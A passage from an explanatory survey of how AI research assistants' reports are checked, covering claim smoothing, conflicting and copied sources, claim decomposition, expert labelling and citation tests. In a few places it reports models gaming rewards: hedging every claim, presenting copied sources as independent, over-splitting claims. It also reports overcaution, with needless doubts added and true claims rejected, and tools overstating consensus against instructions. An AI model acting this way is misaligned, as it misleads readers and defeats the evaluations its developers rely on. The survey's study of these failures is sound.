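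They then had both models write their reports again, with and without the full text of the documents each had originally cited. They also varied whether the models were told to state the conditions behind each result, report disagreements, avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion, and admit when the sources don't settle a question. The table gives the percentage of claims that were materially smoothed.

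| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29 | 61 |
| Web search with instructions | 26 | 44 |
| Full documents | 23 | 51 |
| Full documents with instructions | 12 | 25 |

Each change alone helped modestly, except that instructions helped Sonnet rather more. Making both changes helped more than the sum of the separate gains. For Luna, the separate gains total about 10 percentage points, while the combined gain was 17. This makes sense because a model that has read only a snippet can't follow an instruction to state a study's conditions, and a model that has read the whole study may not mention them unless instructed to.

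One of the improved claims was about how a model can keep learning without forgetting. The original report recommended that protection for old knowledge be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen", although the evidence included successful methods that do freeze parts of the model. The new report, written with the documents and instructions, listed both kinds of method, and the score improved from 4 to 1.

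Opening a page does not ensure that a model receives all the relevant evidence in it. QUEST visited 74 per cent of the pages it cited on these questions, but a second model read them and returned only a summary and extracts relevant to QUEST's search. If a search is for evidence of an attack, the summary and extracts may leave out the paragraph about a faulty valve.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The instructions closely match the judge's criteria, so the models were in effect given the marking scheme. SmoothScore also penalizes only claims that are too strong, so a report that hedged every claim could score very well. GPT-6 Astra, which added redundant doubts to paragraphs that were already sound when asked to prepare them for peer review, might also score very well. Anyone who used SmoothScore as a training reward would need to penalize unnecessary hedging too.

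### When sources disagree

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, deal with a simpler kind of lost evidence, in which some documents support a claim and others contradict it. Many citation checks pass a claim as soon as one document supports it. ConflictScore splits a report into small claims and labels each one against every document as supported, contradicted or irrelevant. It then produces two numbers. The first is the share of claims that have documents on both sides. The second is the average, over all claims, of

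contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

Suppose a report contains three claims. The first has three supporting documents and none against, the second has two on each side, and the third has three for and one against. Two of the three claims have documents against them, so the share of disputed claims is 0.67. The average share of documents against each claim is (0 + 0.50 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.25. Lower is better on both measures, and a writer can lower them by acknowledging the disagreement in the claim itself. For example, "Almost everyone should get the vaccine" may conflict with a document about severe allergies, but documents on both sides support "Most people should get the vaccine, with exceptions for some allergies."

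On 2,293 test cases, the labelling detected 90 per cent of the conflicts and raised a false alarm in about 2 per cent of cases without one. The researchers examined 50 of its errors and attributed 28 to mistakes in the answer key.

In one test, three models wrote short reports from sets of conflicting documents. About half of the claims in those reports had documents both for and against them. Asking the models for balance barely helped. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the share fell from 51.3 per cent to 50.4 with a brief request and 50.2 with detailed rules. For Qwen3, the detailed rules raised it from 53.9 to 55.8 per cent.

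Liu and colleagues suspect that the detailed rules led models to write sentences such as "A reports X, while B reports Y", which the method then split into two one-sided claims. If so, part of the apparent failure is a grading error, because a document that denies X doesn't contradict the claim "A reports X".

Telling a model about the conflicts in its own answer also helped somewhat. On a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, four models improved by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points when they received this feedback and answered again. They scored 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than they did with a prompt that only urged them to consider the evidence carefully.

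ConflictScore wouldn't catch the claim about the water company, because none of the documents contradicts it. It also gives every document equal weight. In one case, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. The model changed its answer after feedback because several official-looking pages described chewing as illegal. Agreement among those pages is weak evidence if they copied one another.

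### When several sources are really one

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All 256 had passed a check for correctness, but a third cited several web pages that traced back to a single original source, which the researchers call *false corroboration*. Most tests of research assistants would miss this, because the answer is right and every citation supports it.

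*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9 per cent of 200,000 news articles had a near-copy at another outlet in the same sample. Most of the copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner or syndicated material.

To see how models treat repeated reports, the researchers invented people, made up false claims about them and asked four models whether the claims were true. With one news report as evidence, Llama 3.2 accepted 6 per cent of the claims and phi4 accepted 21 per cent. With three identical reports from different outlets, Llama 3.2 accepted 71 per cent and phi4 accepted 90 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64 per cent with one report and 76 per cent with three identical ones, a difference that could have been chance, but it accepted every claim when the three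 reports used different wording. All four models are old, and newer ones may accept fewer false claims.

A note explaining that the reports were reprints of one story made little difference to Llama or phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro had accepted 64 per cent of the false claims when given a single report, but with the note it rejected all the claims, including true ones. Gemini overcorrected, because a reader who learns that three reports are really one should be as confident as if they had read only one.

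Repetition doesn't make answers better either. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), researchers gave models up to five copies of the same document, and in most cases the answers were no more often correct. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents.)

Adding more agents has a similar weakness if they all read the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents with a shared feed accepted rumours more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or a judge with access to the original material reviewed their answers.

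#### What a partly independent source is worth

Many sources are neither copies nor fully independent, like the three firms that traced the Binance theft on the same ledgers. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for numerical estimates whose errors follow a bell curve. If k sources have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

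independent sources. Three sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 3 / 2 = 1.5. However many more such sources join them, the total never goes above 1 / 0.5 = 2. An attribution is a yes-or-no question rather than a numerical estimate, so the formula applies to the Binance firms only loosely, but it shows how quickly extra sources lose their value.

An instruction to count each source once can make a model discard evidence. Shao and colleagues gave models several reports from each of two sources, and enough information to calculate the exact probability of the answer. When the reports from each source made independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly, and their average squared distance from the correct probability grew by 0.044. When the reports were exact copies, the same instruction reduced Claude Haiku 5.5's error by 0.030. A research assistant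 needs to estimate how much the sources overlap before deciding how much to discount them.

A model can recognize that sources overlap and still count them as independent. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested this with medical papers, since one clinical trial often produces several. They showed GPT-5.5 two papers and asked which came from a separate trial. It answered correctly in all 10 attempts for each of three treatments. But when they asked it to weigh the evidence, it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent confirmation in 5 out of 5 attempts. In two later cases, an instruction to group papers by trial cut that error from 4 out of 5 attempts to none. Other models gave mixed results, and the researchers discarded many of those models' answers for breaking the required format.

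Software can find some of the copies. Metales and colleagues' program, which compares wording, linked 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints to the original but none of 200 articles that an AI model had reworded. Comparing the names, dates and numbers in the articles caught 91 per cent of the reworded ones. It caught only 17 per cent of real pairs in which two outlets had written up the same agency story, interview or press release, because journalists usually add their own details. A research assistant will often have to look in the article for phrases such as "according to Reuters" and trace them to the original source.

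Training can also help. Zhao and colleagues built a reward model that checks, in order, whether an answer cites a source, cites at least two, draws on independent ones, and notices and handles any conflict between them. They trained a model with only this reward to write answers from a fixed set of documents, and a separate judge's average rating of its answers rose from 2.83 to 4.19 on a seven-point scale. However, an honest answer can't score above 3 under this reward if all the documents trace back to one source, so a model could score higher by presenting copies as independent. The reward needs an exception for questions that have only one source.

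### A literature review of 102 articles

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested how models combine a whole body of research, using studies of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. Schultz had already led a published review of the 102 articles that use the term, so the researchers knew what a good review should contain.

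The first problem was missing evidence. Five AI tools searched for the articles, and the best found 42. With access to a university library, that tool found 82, and another went from 15 to 79. SmoothScore can't detect missing articles because it compares a conclusion only with the documents a report cites.

Three tools then received all 102 articles and wrote reviews covering ten themes. The prompt required a page citation for every claim and prohibited turning "repeated unsupported claims into established facts" or calling anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated one. Each review also had to end with a *claim ledger* listing, for each theme, the claim, the sources for it, the sources that contradict or qualify it, the strength of the evidence and the remaining uncertainty.

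Two experts, including Schultz, rated the reviews without knowing which tool had written each one. Both rated every review higher for accuracy than for insight, and one called the results "fine, but quite uninsightful". All three tools described agreement in the literature more confidently than the articles justified. One tool wrote of "absolute consensus", despite the instruction. One also described the plume as warm, moist air, as several of the articles do, but in the original 1968 definition the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer. The tool had presented a repeated mistake as fact, which the prompt specifically forbade.

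The tools also had trouble telling which articles were about the plume. In a separate task, they correctly identified the 18 that discuss it in depth, but also classed 40 to 79 per cent of the 84 passing mentions as substantial. A tool that makes this mistake could count dozens of authors who only borrowed a phrase as having studied the subject and agreed.

The test covered one topic, with one attempt per tool, and the experts gave the same rating only 24 per cent of the time. The prompt may also partly explain the lack of insight, since it penalized unsupported statements and didn't ask for interpretation. Because every tool had to produce a ledger, the results don't show whether the ledger helped.

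*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) supports this idea. It proposes that every key claim in an AI-written report should link to its specific evidence and show how that evidence supports it. But a ledger with one entry per theme, or even one per conclusion, could still hide smoothing. For example, the entry for the conclusion that hackers made 60 people ill would list three supporting sources and none against. The gap in the evidence would appear only if the model also had to give a source for each connection it made itself, such as the one between the pump and the chlorine.

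## How is a report broken into claims that can be checked one by one?

The claims in a report can get separate ratings only if something first decides where one claim ends and the next begins. Researchers call this step *claim decomposition*, and it usually belongs to a longer procedure. Suppose a report says, "The port closed on Tuesday. It reopened two days later, a triumph for its staff, after losing $2 million." A checking system would typically do the following:

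1. Select the parts that evidence could confirm or refute. "A triumph for its staff" is an opinion, so the system drops it.
2. Split the rest into small claims, such as "It reopened two days later" and "It lost $2 million."
3. Restore the context that each claim lost. "It reopened two days later" becomes "The port reopened on Thursday."
4. Retrieve evidence for each claim, from the web or a fixed collection such as Wikipedia.
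5. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

Language models do most of the work of breaking a report into claims. The systems in this section try to check every factual statement in a text, whereas SmoothScore examines only a report's main conclusions and citation metrics compare claims only with the pages cited for them.

### The first automatic checkers

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, popularized the approach. They had noticed that 40 per cent of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information, so a single verdict per sentence was too crude. They split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and checked these against Wikipedia:

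FActScore = supported claims / all claims

A model's score is the average score of its answers, excluding refusals. ChatGPT scored 58 per cent, and the search engine Perplexity scored 71 per cent even though it could have copied the right Wikipedia page.

The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they roughly meet these conditions. Research reports often meet none of them, because people can reasonably disagree about whether the evidence supports a claim about intent, the date of an attack matters less than who carried it out, and sources conflict.

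Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from biographies written by Perplexity and classed five as subjective. Often, Perplexity had copied an opinion reported in Wikipedia, such as a journalist's praise for an actor, and presented it as its own.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) describes two systems from 2024 that changed parts of the procedure. SAFE added a separate step to replace pronouns and vague references, and it searched Google instead of relying on Wikipedia. It also compared the number of supported claims with a target number, because under FActScore a model could improve its score by saying less. VeriScore split the text and restored context in one step. It extracted only verifiable claims and kept each claim's details of time and place.

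### Claimify and ambiguous sentences

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a system that doesn't assume every sentence has one clear meaning, as SAFE and VeriScore do. Claimify first removes unverifiable content. It then looks for words with an unclear reference and grammar that allows two readings, and checks whether a group of readers would agree on the meaning in context. If they would, it rewrites the sentence clearly and splits it; otherwise, it discards the sentence.

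Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o for every method.

| Method | Claims tested | Claims that follow from the text (%) | Checkable details kept (%) | Uncheckable details left out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6 | 87.4 | 26.2 |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2 | 56.1 | 96.9 |

SAFE kept nearly everything, including opinions, while VeriScore discarded almost half of the checkable details. Claimify gained most by avoiding both problems. GPT-4o also did the grading, but the researchers reviewed 80 sentences by hand and agreed with 97 per cent of its labels for what the claims covered.

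Metropolitansky and Larson also found a better way to test whether extracted claims keep enough context. Suppose a sentence says that John Smith defended government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles, and a system extracts "John Smith supports government regulations." Although the claim looks complete, it omits electric vehicles, so a checker might find Smith opposing regulations in healthcare and mark it false. For each claim, they wrote a second version with as much context as possible, searched for evidence for both versions, and compared the verdicts. Missing context mattered if the verdict changed, or if the evidence for the short version did not support the full one.

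By this test, about 80 per cent of Claimify's claims were satisfactory, only slightly more than the 78 to 79 per cent for SAFE and VeriScore. Roughly one claim in five still had a context problem.

Claimify's instruction to keep track of who said what suits research reports. The model must not turn "John highlights the importance of transparency" into "Transparency is important." But the system treats speculation as unverifiable, so it dropped "This could revolutionize transplantation" and cut a warning that some organisms "may not survive much longer" from a sentence about threats to them. A research assistant that followed the same rule would remove many cautious claims about intent and effect before anyone could rate them.

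### DecMetrics and training a model to split

Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, turned the qualities of a good split into a reward for training. The reward is the sum of three scores, with equal weights by default:

- **Completeness** is the probability, according to a small language model, that the claims together cover the original text.
- **Correctness** is the share of claims that the original text supports.
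- **Semantic entropy** measures how little the claims overlap. The method puts overlapping claims in one group and calculates −Σ p log p, where p is the share of claims in each group.

Using natural logarithms, the entropy of four claims is 1.39 if all four are distinct and 0.56 if three are paraphrases of each other.

The correctness score compares each claim with the biography itself, so it would detect splitting errors that FActScore would miss. For example, if a biography gives the wrong birth date and the splitting model replaces it with the right one, the claim passes the fact-check and the biography's FActScore rises.

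Huang trained the scoring model on Wikipedia summaries split into smaller and smaller claims. It judged 99.1 per cent of similar test examples correctly, compared with 94.3 per cent for the best existing model. On MultiNLI, a general test of whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 72 per cent, while the best existing model scored 94 per cent. A developer would need to test the model on research reports before using its scores as a reward.

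The reward also has problems for separating claim types. Two claims count as overlapping if one follows from the other. "A rival broke into the port's computers to copy the customer list" implies "A rival broke into the port's computers", so a split that keeps both scores lower on entropy, even though the first claim is about intent, the second is about attribution, and they need different evidence. Entropy also keeps rising with the number of distinct claims, reaching 2.08 for eight, while completeness and correctness can't exceed 1, so a model could gain reward by splitting claims too finely.

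### TriQua and partial credit

A claim with more context is easier to check, but one wrong detail can make the whole claim fail. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger use the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." VeriScore keeps this as one claim, so the claim would score zero if the year were wrong.

TriQua stores a core statement (France, has a population of, 64.5 million) and attaches the year and the exclusion as *qualifiers*. It searches for evidence using the statement and its qualifiers together, then marks which part is wrong. The core statement and each qualifier count as one unit each, so the sentence would score 2/3 if only the year were wrong.

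Liu and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 157 ChatGPT biographies. With their main model, TriQua's scores were off by 8.2 percentage points on average and VeriScore's by 9.0. When they scored each core statement and its qualifiers as a single unit, TriQua's error rose to 9.2 points, so partial credit helped. The biographies mostly contain names, dates and jobs, which suit this format better than an argument about motives.

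For a research assistant, TriQua's instructions matter more than this modest gain. They require hedges such as "may" to stay in the core statement, allow a cause to be a qualifier, and turn "Officials say the bank failed" into (Officials, say, the bank failed). These rules preserve the source and the hedge, but a checker that finds the officials' statement will mark the claim as supported without checking whether the bank failed.

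### How finely to cut

A system can always split a claim into smaller ones. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains the claim "California exists", which is true but useless. People disagree about where to stop. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, ask how many facts "The dog was brown and very tall" contains. Their annotators worked on German administrative documents, and agreement varied widely even after several revisions of the guidelines. They disagreed especially about how finely to split the text and whether to repeat conditions in each claim. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), people and ChatGPT split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims.

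The way a report is split into claims changes its score. Suppose a report says, "Hackers broke into the port's computers on 3 May and delayed 40 ships," and everything is true except the delay. If the system splits the sentence into two claims, the break-in and the delay, the sentence scores 50 per cent. If it also lists the date and "The port has computers" as separate claims, the sentence scores 75 per cent.

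*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) found the same effect in real data. The same biographies got different FActScores depending on how they were split into claims. Across methods, the average number of claims per biography that the original sentences supported ranged from 20.0 to 42.3. Comparing two models is therefore fair only if both models' texts are split by the same method. A model trained on such a score could also learn to add trivial facts.

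Outright mistakes in splitting seem less common. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a checker for answers about animal health, reports that a review of 120 splits by hand found problems in 11, mostly minor. Five of the 11 splits slightly changed the meaning. Correcting the splits changed the average score very little.

It is less clear whether splitting makes fact-checking more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that it left GPT-4's accuracy almost unchanged, at two to four times the cost. On short claims that came with their evidence, Liu and colleagues' main model scored slightly higher judging each claim whole than using TriQua (86.2 against 85.9 out of 100), and a smaller model scored clearly higher (87.6 against 83.5). *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) suggests one reason. Splitting helped when each small claim had evidence chosen for it, but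 could hurt when every small claim got the same evidence as the original.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes how leaving claims whole can also cause errors, because models accepted statements with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. The tests in which whole claims did better required only one verdict per claim. A research assistant that has to express confidence that a break-in happened but uncertainty about its motive needs to split the claim, even if splitting doesn't improve the overall verdict.

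#### Losing the connection between claims

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can lose the causal link between them, even when every name and number is kept. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) discusses the sentence "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline," which its method splits into "The database crashed at 09:18 UTC" and "The website went offline." The split passes the paper's main checks because each claim makes one assertion and no name or time is missing from the pair. The paper notes that the second claim has lost the time. That claim has also lost the cause, so a checker could confirm both events without finding any evidence that one led to the other.

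One of their test sets treats such splits as correct. Its builders joined sentences with words such as "and", "but" and "because" and used the original sentences as the answer key. In the 100-sentence version, the rate for "because" is 72 per cent. A splitting model trained to match these answers would learn to delete effect claims.

### One sentence, split badly and well

Consider this invented sentence: "Officials say group X probably leaked the files to sway the vote, which cost the party the election." A careless system might produce three claims:

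- Group X leaked the files.
- Group X swayed the vote.
- The leak cost the party the election.

The attribution claim no longer includes "officials say" or "probably". A search would find many articles repeating the officials' accusation, and a checker might accept them as proof. The split also changes swaying the vote from the group's purpose to something it achieved, so a later check may mark the report wrong for a claim it never made.

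The ending is harder, because "which cost the party the election" could be part of what the officials said or the writer's own addition. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss a similar sentence that begins "According to CNN". Claimify discarded that whole sentence because it couldn't determine whether the last claim came from CNN or the writer, and it might discard this one too. A research assistant can usually do better because it has the officials' statement and can check it. It should record the source as unclear until it has checked.

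A good split would look like this:

| Claim | Claim type | Who asserts it | Hedge | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials said that group X probably leaked the files to sway the vote | reported claim | the writer | none | nothing else here |
| Somebody leaked the files | occurrence | officials | none | nothing else here |
| Group X leaked the files | attribution | officials | "probably" | a leak having happened |
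| Group X leaked them to sway the vote | intent | officials | "probably" | group X having leaked them |
| The party lost the election | occurrence | the writer | none | nothing else here |
| The party would have won without the leak | effect | unclear | none | the leak and the defeat |

The model can keep the six-row table for this sentence in its notes and write in the report, "Officials say group X probably leaked the files, and they believe it wanted to sway the vote. It is unknown whether the leak caused the party to lose the election." The model should write "unknown" only after it has looked for evidence that the leak affected the result.

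The attribution and intent claims don't depend on the reported claim, since group X could have leaked the files even if the officials had said nothing. If investigators later prove that another group leaked them, those two claims fail, and the other four rows don't change.

Existing systems record parts of this table. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), a system for checking answers about company finances, gives each claim a type, including one for causes. To check each claim separately, it doesn't record which claims depend on others. This makes the results easier to audit, but it can count one error several times. For example, if the party had accidentally published the files itself, there would have been no leak, and four of the six claims in the table would fail because of the same error.

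To avoid counting the same error twice, FActScore's human annotators could remove a claim as irrelevant if it depended on an earlier unsupported claim. But this hides whether the later claim would have been reasonable if the earlier one had been true. For a research report, it would be better to ask, "If there was a leak, how strong is the evidence that group X was behind it?" The answer is a conditional probability, which is also required to calculate the probability that there was a leak and group X was behind it.

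### How well can experts check the claims?

Even when a report is split perfectly into claims, someone still has to judge each claim correctly. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested in *DeepFact* whether experts can do this for research reports. They recruited PhD-level specialists who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. Each specialist proposed six questions, AI systems wrote reports on them, and the specialist chose the three reports they felt most confident checking.

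A quarter of the claims the experts checked were hidden tests with known answers. Some of these tests were true claims with a narrow scope and a clear source. In the other tests, the researchers had planted an error, such as a reversed cause or a missing qualifier. The experts knew there would be hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. They got 60.8 per cent of the tests right.

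The experts were wrong about four in ten of the hidden claims in the final test set, but that rate can't be applied directly to an ordinary report, because 120 of the 143 hidden claims had planted errors. Somebody who rejected every claim would have scored 84 per cent. If the experts correctly approved all 23 sound claims, they caught 64 of the 120 errors, or 53 per cent. About 27 per cent of the reports' ordinary claims were unsupported. On that mixture, the same experts would be right about 87 per cent of the time if natural errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, but they would still miss nearly half of the errors.

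#### Challenge and revision

Huang and colleagues then let AI agents challenge the experts' labels. An agent that disagreed with a label had to submit evidence and an explanation. The expert compared these with the existing reasons and decided whether to change the label. Over three rounds, with stronger agents each time, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4, 85.3 and then 90.9 per cent.

The experts did not accept everything the agents told them. By the end of the first of these rounds, they had corrected their own mistakes on 22.4 per cent of the hidden claims after seeing an agent's evidence, and had rejected a wrong challenge on 13.3 per cent. They had accepted a wrong challenge on only 2.8 per cent, and had kept a wrong answer when the agent was right on another 5.6 per cent.

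The expert and the agent were both wrong on 11.2 per cent of the claims. The procedure has trouble catching these errors because it sends a claim back to the expert only when the two disagree. A stronger agent may expose the error later, but if experts and agents trust the same flawed paper, the label will stay wrong and look well confirmed.

The work took more than 400 expert-hours. The first labelling took about two thirds of that time, and the three rounds of challenges took the rest. Checking only three quarters of the disputes would have given almost the same final accuracy, 89.5 per cent.

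#### Checkers built for simple facts

Huang and colleagues used the revised labels to test automatic checkers on 621 claims. All the systems in this table used GPT-4.1.

| Checker | Accuracy (%) | Supported claims accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5 | 37.0 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0 | 51.2 |
| SAFE | 55.9 | 40.6 |
| FIRE | 58.5 | 58.3 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1 | 98.9 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4 | 88.2 |

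About 59 per cent of the claims were supported, so a checker that accepted every claim would be right about 59 per cent of the time. None of the first four checkers did better. They judge claims from search snippets and often reject a claim when no snippet states it directly, but in research reports the support is often spread across a paper. GPT-Researcher, an ordinary research assistant that the team used as a checker, instead wrongly accepted claims because a source was on the same topic.

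DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, finds documents and then searches each one for answers to detailed questions about the claim. This costs about $1.16 per claim, or $232 for a report with 200 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten lowers the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy also falls, to 76.3 per cent.

DeepFact-Eval probably had an advantage, since versions of it were the challengers in two of the three rounds that produced the labels. Huang and colleagues warn that repeated revision can fit a benchmark to its challengers' tendencies. But the checker also did well on data it had not helped to label. Its verdicts matched 84.6 per cent of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims. The figure rose to 94.7 per cent after the researchers reviewed the disagreements and traced most to problems with the labels or the wording of the claims.

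#### What this means for training

Developers often call the labels they train on "ground truth", but a model trained on labels learns to predict the labels, including the mistakes. Suppose labels are wrong at random one time in ten. A claim with a 0.98 chance of being true will then get the label "true" with a probability of

0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.88

Under a proper scoring rule that uses these labels, the model gets its best expected score by stating 0.88, so it learns to be too cautious about well-supported claims.

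Labelling mistakes do more harm when they mostly go in one direction. For example, labellers might approve every true claim but also 47 per cent of false ones. The experts in DeepFact would have approved false claims at this rate if they had approved every true one. If a claim has a 0.20 chance of being true, such as the claim that the break-in delayed the port's ships, these labellers would label it "true" with a probability of 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.47 = 0.58. A model trained on their labels would learn to call an improbable effect slightly more likely than not, and it would look well calibrated when tested on labels from the same people.

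A developer should measure how accurate the labels are before training on them. The developer can do this by mixing in claims with known answers, without telling the labellers which ones they are, as long as the results show separately how many true claims the labellers approve and how many false ones they catch. The developer should also report results for each claim type, because people who are good at checking dates may be poor at judging causes. Finally, the developer should store each label with its evidence and a version number, to be able to correct it later and know which models were trained on the old version.

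A developer would need to change two features of DeepFact's labels for this purpose. First, Huang and colleagues label whole sentences, to avoid errors from splitting, and a sentence gets a bad label if any part of it fails. The sentence about group X would probably get the single label "inconclusive", which merges the verdicts on its separate claims. Second, when they score checkers, they combine "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported". A model trained on the combined labels would learn to treat "nobody knows why they did it" and "that is not why they did it" as the same answer.

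## Do citations show that a claim is supported?

A reader who clicks on a citation may find a dead link, a page about something else, or a page on the right subject that doesn't back the claim. Even a page that does back it may have had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. A citation test can therefore ask four questions. Suppose a report claims that a rival port broke into a port's computers, and cites the port's incident report:

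| Question | How to test it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Open the link | Whether the page is about the break-in |
| Is it relevant? | Compare the subject of the page with the subject of the claim | Whether it backs the claim that the rival did it |
| Does it support the claim? | Check the claim against the text | Whether the model used the page |
| Did the model rely on it? | Remove the page and see whether the answer changes | Whether the incident report is right |

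The third question is about source support, meaning whether the cited source backs the claim. The fourth is about citation faithfulness, meaning whether the model relied on the source it cites or added the citation afterwards. Most audits cover source support but not citation faithfulness.

### Citation precision and recall

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called ALCE, and researchers still use its two citation measures. One of them, *citation recall*, is the share of statements that are fully supported by their citations taken together. A statement without a citation scores zero.

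*Citation precision* is the share of citations that are relevant and belong to a fully supported statement. A citation is irrelevant if it can't support the statement alone and the statement's other citations are enough without it. A language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another makes these decisions.

Here are both measures for an invented paragraph of four sentences:

| Statement | Citations | Full support? | Citations that pass |
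|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody broke into the port's computers on 3 May. | A (incident report), B (history of the port) | yes, from A alone | A |
| The intruder used malware that a rival port had bought. | C (analysis of the malware), D (sales record) | yes, from C and D together | C, D |
| The rival wanted the customer list. | E (article about customers leaving the rival) | no | none |
| The cranes slowed down that week. | none | no | none |

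Two of the four statements have full support, so citation recall is 0.50. Three of the five citations pass, so citation precision is 0.60.

ChatGPT scored 73.6 per cent for citation recall and 72.5 per cent for citation precision on one of ALCE's question sets in 2023. When Gao and colleagues had the model answer from memory and then used a search program to attach the best-matching passage to each sentence, the answers were nearly as accurate, but citation recall was only 26.7 per cent. They also found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the first search result and citing it, even if the result didn't answer the question. A developer who used these scores as a training reward would need to reward useful answers too.

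Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their precision measure overlooks partial support. *ALiiCE* (2024) gives an example in which one source supports a whole sentence and a second supports only half of it. ALCE's rule treats the second citation as redundant, although a reader might well want it. If no combination of sources supports the whole sentence, every citation scores zero, even one that supports most of it.

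### Dead and invented links

Checking whether a page exists requires no judgment about meaning. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links in reports from ten systems. They looked up each link that did not open in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and classed it as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it had none.

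Depending on the system, 5 to 18 per cent of links did not open, and 3 to 13 per cent had no archived copy. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate of both. For OpenAI's deep research, 10.1 per cent of links did not open, but about two thirds of those had once led to real pages. Readers can often still find such pages in an archive, which they can't do when a link is invented.

Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented links lower bounds. That is doubtful, because real pages that the archive never saved count as invented.

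They also collected 168,021 links from three models' answers to questions written by experts. The share that did not open ranged from 5.4 per cent in business to 11.4 per cent in theology. In healthcare and medicine, where a missing source could do real harm, 17.4 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links did not open, which was one of the worst results.

Bad links are fairly easy to fix. The researchers gave the three models a tool that runs the same checks and let them correct their links before finishing. The share of links that failed dropped from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures may be too low, since the paper's breakdown still lists 1.8 per cent of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented. The tool also couldn't classify about a fifth of the links from GPT-5.1 and Claude, often because websites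 block automated visits. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected.

### Relevant pages that don't support the claim

Citations now usually link to a working page on the right subject, but that is little evidence that the page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by having them write reports with citations. A program matched each citation to the sentences it covered, and a language model then judged separately whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the facts stated. The table gives the percentage of citations that passed each test for five of the models, all of which now have successors.

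| Model | Link works | Relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

A citation scored zero in the last column if the source contradicted the claim, if the source didn't mention it, or if the judge was unsure, so GPT-5.4's result doesn't mean that about half of its claims were false. The program also assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covers all the uncited sentences before it, so some failures may involve sentences that the citation wasn't meant to support.

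Onweller and colleagues also varied how many searches and other tool calls two models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, factual support fell from 78.6 to 16.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0 to 57.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Relevance stayed above 92 per cent for both. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload. Another possible reason is that more searching leads to longer reports with more specific claims, which give the judge more chances to find a fault. Either way, developers can't assume that more searching produces better-supported claims.

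#### DeepTRACE

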